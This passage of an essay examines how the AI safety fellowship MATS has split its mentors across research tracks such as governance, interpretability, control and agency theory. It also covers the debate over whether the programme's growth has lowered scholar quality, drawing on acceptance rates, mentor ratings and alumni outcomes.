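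A commenter who worked in AI policy thought this was too slow. ERA, another AI safety fellowship, was putting two thirds of its fellows on governance, and the commenter wanted MATS to move towards a similar share. AI companies can attract and pay technical researchers much more easily than governments can, so the commenter thought another governance researcher would add more than another technical one. Kidd had pointed out that many scholars wanted to work at the leading AI companies because those companies had the best teams in their fields. The commenter replied that MATS had picked those fields and was therefore partly responsible for the scholars' interests.

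That seems right to me as a point about responsibility, though it doesn't settle how much governance MATS should support.

Kidd replied that there was a shortage of mentors, and that GovAI, RAND and other programmes were already making good use of those available. Some mentors may also have avoided MATS because of its association with alignment and the surrounding Berkeley communities. He said MATS would try to support many of ERA's governance mentors if ERA closed.

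Fifteen governance researchers applied to mentor for winter 2024–25 and MATS turned down nine of them, so a lack of willing mentors can't explain what happened next. By January 2026 Kidd had a different explanation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the selection committee, which includes many governance researchers, had historically rated governance applicants relatively low. He thought governance research was harder to do well because it is less obvious what would be useful. He also argued that technical work supports policy, since evaluations and demonstrations give lawmakers something concrete to act on.

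Kidd said in the same interview that governance's share had stayed the same, within a few percent, for two years. This roughly matches the figures: governance had 10% of the mentor entries in summer 2024, 16% of mentors in winter 2024–25 and 10% in winter 2026. In a cohort of 38, the difference between 10% and 16% is about two people.

### New labels in 2025 and 2026

Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, reports 98 scholars and 57 mentors in the summer 2025 cohort. A commenter counted 55 mentors on MATS's website. MATS says the mentors came from AI companies, nonprofits, universities and policy groups. This list gives little idea of how many people worked on each agenda.

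Kidd's breakdown for winter 2026 is more useful. Its percentages are probably shares of mentors, since Labenz had asked him how many mentors were in each category, and they add up to 102% because of rounding. Interpretability was back up to 26%, from 18% a year earlier, so the earlier cut was partly reversed. Oversight and control had fallen from 29% to 18%, while evaluations had risen from 21% to 27%. Security, which had no track of its own in winter 2024–25, made up 9%.

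Interpretability research itself changed somewhat between 2023 and 2026, though. According to MATS, Nanda's stream (a mentor's group of scholars) in the summer 2026 programme included work that doesn't look inside a model, such as reading and editing its written reasoning. Arthur Conmy's stream tested interpretability methods against simpler techniques on safety problems.

By then MATS had also reorganized its tracks. Kidd explained in January that the new tracks were based on the kind of work and the kind of person who does it, rather than on how the research is supposed to reduce risk. MATS combined control, oversight, evaluations and similar hands-on work into a single "empirical" track.

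This makes later cohorts hard to compare with earlier ones. With the old six tracks, the winter 2026 shares give an effective number of tracks of about 5.1. Merging evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control into one track, while keeping the other three separate, lowers it to about 1.9. If the three merged tracks are likely to fail together, 1.9 is the more informative number.

The summer 2026 programme also had a "megastream", in which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere shared one application. Dozens of them pitched projects in the first week, and scholars had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Much of the final mix of projects for these scholars is decided after they arrive, so it is hard to infer from the number of mentors in each track.

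For autumn 2026, MATS listed seven tracks: empirical, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The last two were new. The biosecurity track is about preventing AI from contributing to a biological catastrophe. The founding track is for people who want to start organisations or programmes, so MATS's portfolio no longer consists only of research agendas.

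The mix of research also affects MATS's budget. For winter 2027, MATS offered scholars on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, and all other scholars up to $8,000.

### From theory to experiment

The most disputed change, which spans these tracks, is a shift from theoretical toward empirical research. Kidd described it in late 2025, in the comments on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, as "an increasing pivot from more theoretical to empirical" mentors and agendas. He had earlier called the winter 2023–24 cohort the most dominated by empirical research up to that point.

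The mentor lists support his account. The winter 2023–24 mentors included Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesianism; David "davidad" Dalrymple, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI systems; and Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who work on cooperative AI. Thirteen of that winter's 23 mentors were on Kidd's list for summer 2024, but none of these four were. John Wentworth, known for his work on natural abstractions, was a mentor in summer 2023 but was on neither of the next two lists. Ethan Perez and Owain Evans, who run experiments on language models, were not mentors that winter but returned for summer 2024.

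Some of the theorists may have left by choice, and others joined, including Jan Kulveit in cooperative AI and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in value alignment. The agency track's share of mentors stayed fairly steady, at 16% in winter 2024–25 and 12% a year later.

But that label is broad. One commenter counted five agency mentors in a recent cohort and thought only two worked on the basic principles of agency, while two worked on AI agents and one mostly on AI consciousness and welfare. The commenter recalled six mentors working on something close to those principles in an early, smaller cohort. If these counts are right, both the number and the share of mentors doing this kind of theory have fallen. Summer 2026 still had a stream on the conditions under which people can justifiably trust AI systems, and another at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations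 of how neural networks behave.

A commenter named Jeremy made a much harsher accusation under Kidd's essay, writing that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors focused on the real problems in technical alignment and replaced them with people working on "useless but easy problems". He was arguing against Kidd's claim that founders and field-builders multiply the amount of good research. He worried that newcomers switch from the hard problem to an easier one, in which case a bigger programme would mostly produce more of the wrong work.

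Kidd replied that Jeremy meant two mentors, both of whom had a lot of support from PIBBSS, and that one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar. He thought both did important research and called the decision tough. He said he had relied on past scholars' feedback and on the selection committee, which included experts in the mentors' field. He had also offered to help both mentors hire. He disagreed that the newer mentors' problems were useless, but admitted that choosing a committee introduces some bias, and asked for nominations.

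Jeremy confirmed that Kidd had identified the right two people and said he didn't know the details. Within hours of posting his comment, he had also added a note calling it "very low effort criticism without argument".

"Nearly all" and "two" can both be accurate if only a handful of MATS mentors ever worked on what Jeremy considers the real problems. Two people would be about 5% of the mentors in winter 2024–25, but a third of the six in the agency track. The number of departures therefore doesn't settle much. They disagree about which problems are real, and the selection figures don't measure that.

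Jeremy later softened his criticism further. He called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had come across and said it supported good research overall. He said most of his complaints were about mistakes he thought most of the field was making. He still held Kidd responsible for doing better than the field, and didn't accept deferring to a committee as an excuse. He would accept a direct defence of the choice of research, and he gave Kidd and his colleagues credit for being willing to offer one.

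## Whether growth and breadth have lowered quality

Jeremy's complaint was about which mentors MATS backs. Other critics worry more about the scholars. Some think a bigger programme admits weaker people, and some think it pushes good people into quick, publishable projects when they should be thinking. Others suspect that a programme with so many agendas must be supporting some weak research. People often combine these criticisms, but any one could be true without the others, and only the last is about the portfolio itself.

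### The reply to "mass movement building"

In May 2023 Kidd answered critics who thought AI safety was recruiting too fast. They feared that training programmes would produce more researchers than there were jobs, and that some of them would end up making AI more capable. They also worried that a rush of naive or overly deferential newcomers would make the field's thinking worse. Kidd wrote that MATS considered these "real and important concerns".

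Kidd responded to the concern about jobs by pointing to three alumni who had started teams or organisations that could hire others. On capabilities, he argued that the median scholar was already a master's or PhD student in a technical subject and would probably have gone into AI anyway. MATS also tried to deter careerists by paying much less than an industry internship, asking hard questions about AI safety in the application, and expecting scholars to know the material of an introductory course. Kidd gave reasons, but no data, for his estimate that one more scholar working on safety would offset the harm of five to ten more capabilities researchers. By that estimate, a cohort could lose a few people to capabilities and still do far more good than harm.

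He argued that the portfolio would help limit deference because scholars spent more time with one another than with their mentors, and in a cohort with many agendas they would meet people who disagreed with their mentor. MATS deliberately mixed scholars from different streams in its housing and discussion groups. Each scholar also had to write a plan that named a threat and explained how the project would reduce it. Several scholars had switched mentors when their interests changed, which suggests that they weren't simply deferring.

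This is the best argument that breadth improves quality, but a commenter spotted a problem with it. Naivety and deference are nearly opposite faults, and newcomers may stay naive because they learn from equally inexperienced peers instead of their mentors. Mixing agendas could therefore reduce deference but increase naivety. It also does little for scholars who have no opinion about the underlying problem.

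### Have the scholars got worse?

The argument restarted in November 2025 under *AI safety undervalues founders*, where Kidd had written that he didn't really understand the fear of dilution, because programmes could keep their standards high however many people applied. He also expected growth to do more good overall even if the average researcher got worse.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied that filtering gets harder as a field grows, because people who want to get in learn which signals selectors look for, and those signals become less informative. Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka was astonished and thought it "very very obvious" that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that half of those finishing the programme couldn't really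 explain why AI might be an existential risk, but allowed that they might be better at machine learning.

Kidd said the claim about half the participants didn't match his experience. He said MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). He also said mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, had "consistently increased".

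A participant in both the fourth cohort (summer 2023) and the eighth (summer 2025) guessed that quality had declined slightly. The participant found fewer very impressive people in the eighth cohort, but also fewer very incompetent ones. Some in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. The participant also remembered having to take an online safety course before the fourth cohort but not before the eighth, so MATS may have dropped one of the safeguards Kidd described in 2023.

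That is one person's memory of two cohorts, but it fits another commenter's theory. Early scholars had to be interested in an obscure field, so they may have been weaker on average but more varied, with more people at the very top. If most of MATS's impact comes from a few exceptional scholars, as its staff believe, then the quality of those few matters more than the median that Kidd and Habryka were arguing about.

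The change could also have happened without anybody gaming the system. People who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first few rounds. Once they had been through the programme, later and larger cohorts had to draw on people newer to the subject.

### What acceptance rates can show

Habryka replied that his theory predicted a falling acceptance rate, since a programme that faces more attempts to game it will also reject more people. A falling rate could therefore mean either a better cohort or a worse pool of applicants.

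A made-up example shows how much the quality of the applicant pool matters. Suppose applicants' ability follows a bell curve, and selectors' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with it. A programme that accepts the top 33% gets scholars who average 0.55 standard deviations above the typical applicant, while one that accepts the top 4.3% gets scholars who average 1.06 above. With equally good pools, the stricter programme's scholars are better by about half a standard deviation. A fall of more than that in the average applicant's ability would make the average scholar worse despite the stricter selection.

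The benefit of selectivity also depends on how well MATS can judge applicants. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of scholars in three successive cohorts. It concluded that selectors might hope to identify people likely to do badly, but that ranking the top fifth was largely guesswork. This supports Kidd's case for growth, because people just below the cut-off may be about as good as those just above it. Kidd has also said that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers.

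The acceptance rate has since stopped falling. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for that summer's programme, an acceptance rate of about 5.5%.

### What the ratings can show

Kidd's other figures are more relevant, and MATS has since analysed them. Its *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares the ratings out of ten that mentors gave scholars. Its *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* tests whether scholars who did well in the coding test also got good ratings.

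| Cohort | Mentor ratings | Mean | 8 or higher | Correlation with coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% | 0.02 |

When Kidd wrote that ratings had consistently increased, the winter 2026 cohort hadn't started. Over the three cohorts before it, the mean rating rose slightly and then fell. He may have been comparing those cohorts with earlier ones, or referring only to the ratings of technical ability. The overall rating averages four scores, for knowledge of the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. If the technical scores rose while the average stayed flat, the scores for safety knowledge and commitment must have fallen, and Habryka would be right about what had changed.

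Winter 2026 looks better, but MATS constructed an overall score for that cohort only afterwards. Its analysts called the ratings "remarkably stable" and pointed out that keeping them stable while growing is an achievement of sorts. Judging from the table, the number of ratings of 8 or higher rose from about 21 to 37. If the ratings are comparable, growth has given the field more strong scholars without lowering the quality of the typical scholar.

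Mentors' ratings of scholars may not be comparable across cohorts, because the mentors changed. Suppose theorists give their scholars 6.5 on average and empirical researchers give theirs 7.5. If the share of theorists falls from half to a fifth, the programme's mean rating rises from 7.0 to 7.3, even if the scholars are no better. That is about as large as the whole increase between summer 2024 and winter 2026. Habryka suspected something similar and asked whether MATS had ratings over time for individual mentors. Those would be more convincing, although a mentor who becomes famous will also attract better applicants.

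Rising coding scores are even weaker evidence that scholars are improving. The scores did predict who got in. In the three cohorts MATS tested, an accepted applicant had outscored a rejected one in 70–78% of random pairings. But they didn't predict how mentors later rated the scholars. This may be partly because MATS had already turned away most of the low scorers, but its analysts still recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS also recorded some results as cheating and counted them as zero, so at least some applicants tried to game selection.

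In winter 2024–25 and summer 2025, scholars with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.33. Selection alone can produce this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily support Habryka's view. If MATS accepts some people for their coding and others for their commitment, the two will be negatively correlated among those accepted, even if they are unrelated among applicants.

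### What counts as a good scholar

Habryka thought ratings had risen because more mentors wanted "basically just ML skill", and Kidd said this was basically correct. More and more mentors cared mainly about carrying out research, which Kidd considered "a feature, not a bug". He thought the share of strong Connectors had fallen but their number had generally grown with the programme, because MATS considered diversity when it chose mentors. He also said strategy workshops and reading groups had drawn little interest.

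Commenters disagree about whether a scholar needs to understand why AI might be dangerous. One argued that people can build useful tools for alignment research without believing in existential risk. Others replied that MATS has no control over people after they leave, and that someone who doesn't understand the danger will tend to move into capabilities research for the money. The second argument is stronger for a training programme than for an employer, since most of a scholar's career comes after the programme.

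MATS has begun to test for this. In the summer 2026 application, it asked people to rank risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched its own reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth of applicants, compared with 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth. The number of safety courses and programmes an applicant had done predicted almost nothing. The analysis mentions an internal memo in which Chris Ackerman called for stricter filtering, so Habryka's worry has some support inside MATS.

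A test like this has a drawback for a programme that values disagreement, because applicants who have thought a lot about AI risk and reached an unusual conclusion will score badly, as will those who have never thought about it. Asking applicants to defend their ranking would be better, though their answers would take longer to mark and they could rehearse those too.

### Does breadth mean weaker research?

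All of this would apply equally if every scholar worked on the same agenda. The objection to breadth is that it leads MATS to support agendas that don't deserve it. The ratings from MATS's own advisors partly support this objection, since the mentors it accepts for diversity have lower scores than those it accepts automatically. The lower scores are evidence of weaker research only to the extent that the scores are reliable.

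Few of the critics asked for less variety. The participant from the fourth and eighth cohorts came closest, and suggested that MATS lacked a research direction and might do better with a strong researcher in charge. The participant thought someone as opinionated as Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would probably remove 80% of the mentors and cut the programme to 10 or 20 people, but wasn't sure this would work and worried about committing everything to the wrong direction. Habryka similarly said that almost nobody on the staff was a great researcher and that this made the programme harder to steer.

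Other critics wanted more variety. One commenter had objected to the amount of mechanistic interpretability in the winter 2023–24 cohort. They thought better of the programme after it changed, and thought the field would now be worse off if it hadn't. Another commenter in the founders thread warned that AI safety nonprofits get most of their feedback from funders, AI companies and Bay Area prestige, and so drift towards what the companies want. Kidd replied that MATS countered this by being "a broad church", with diversity picks and a selection committee of people who think differently. He also expected growth to help. So far, though, growth has come with a shift towards empirical research, so size alone isn't enough to ensure variety.

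Critics associate much of the quality they say MATS has lost, such as conceptual clarity and an interest in strategy, with the theorists who used to mentor there. Picking mentors for diversity is one of the few ways to bring such people back, so breadth looks more like a remedy for the critics' complaint than its cause.

### Shallow projects

In the same thread, a MATS mentor, apparently Richard Ngo, wrote that he thought a large majority of the projects at a recent cohort's final poster session were fairly "shallow" investigations. He accepted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but saw few projects even heading that way. He also disagreed with Habryka about what to look for, because he considered caring about existential risk less important than wanting to understand very deeply how intelligence works.

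He blamed incentives. A mentor may want scholars to think carefully, but the scholars' careers benefit most from work that others can easily assess. He had spent his own internship with Owain Evans in 2017 sitting and thinking about AI safety for three months. It led to some blog posts and, he thought, helped him think more deeply later. He had now chosen scholars who would be happy to do the same, and didn't yet know how it would go. This fits MATS's *Richard Ngo* page, which describes a highly abstract stream that selects scholars mainly for clarity of reasoning.

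He walked around one poster session and made no comparison with earlier cohorts, so his account doesn't show that projects have become shallower. But there is good evidence of the pressure he described. Drew and colleagues found that over 60% of scholars at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme considered their publication record an obstacle. When MATS asked alumni in late 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three together received more than twice as many mentions.

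MATS's selection process also works against outsiders who might bring a new approach. For empirical applicants in summer 2026, research skills made up half of the overall score, and MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the streams they wanted. Someone with perfect research skills from a distant field would lose 20 points out of 100. This penalty makes sense if a project has to produce results in three months.

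Giving scholars more time is the obvious remedy. When a commenter suggested that scholars had to compete for extension funding, Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 75% of scholars into the last six-month extension. For autumn 2026, MATS advertised a ten-week programme and said that over 80% of scholars get a further 6 to 12 months. Those scholars would have about 8 to 14 months in total, which reaches the lower end of the 12 to 24 months that Kidd once thought a Connector needed. But scholars still apply for the extension partway through the programme, so the first few weeks may remain a bad time to sit and think.

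### What happens to alumni

While raising money for the 2026 programmes, Kidd reported that 80% of alumni from before 2025 worked on AI safety and that 10% had founded safety organisations or teams, such as Apollo Research and Timaeus. In the founders thread, he estimated that about 2% worked on capabilities at frontier labs. He was replying to someone who had helped run recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and whose most obvious success had been a participant who went to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

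These figures are evidence against the fear that MATS mostly trains people for capabilities research, although "working on AI safety" covers many kinds of work. MATS reported that 61% of scholars in the spring 2024 extension were working full-time on safety within five months. A third were independent researchers, and 17% had not found a job by that December, so the fear about jobs was reasonable for some scholars, at least for a while.

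The figures can't show how much of this is due to MATS. Kidd has said that the programme tries to speed up researchers more than to convert people to the field, so many alumni might have worked on AI safety anyway. MATS's late-2025 survey doesn't help much either, because it includes only alumni who chose to respond. Its breakdown also places at least half the respondents from every cohort at frontier labs, which is hard to reconcile with Kidd's estimate that 22% of all alumni do safety work at for-profit companies of any kind.

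Outside evaluations provide little evidence. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, but it includes only those who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and its author described the results as directional. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* estimates that such programmes have cost at least $70 million and concludes that nobody can say much about their impact. It suggests that cheap retrospective studies are possible without slowing the programmes.

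MATS largely agrees. When it advertised for an analyst in September 2026, it wrote that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be" (*Impact Analyst*, 2026). The analyst's questions include which of MATS's past research bets are strong and which are weak. One cheap study would follow the 63 or so people on the waiting list for summer 2026 and compare those who never got a place with scholars who narrowly got one. To learn how breadth affects quality, MATS would also have to compare scholars whose mentors it accepted for diversity with scholars whose mentors it accepted for their ratings.
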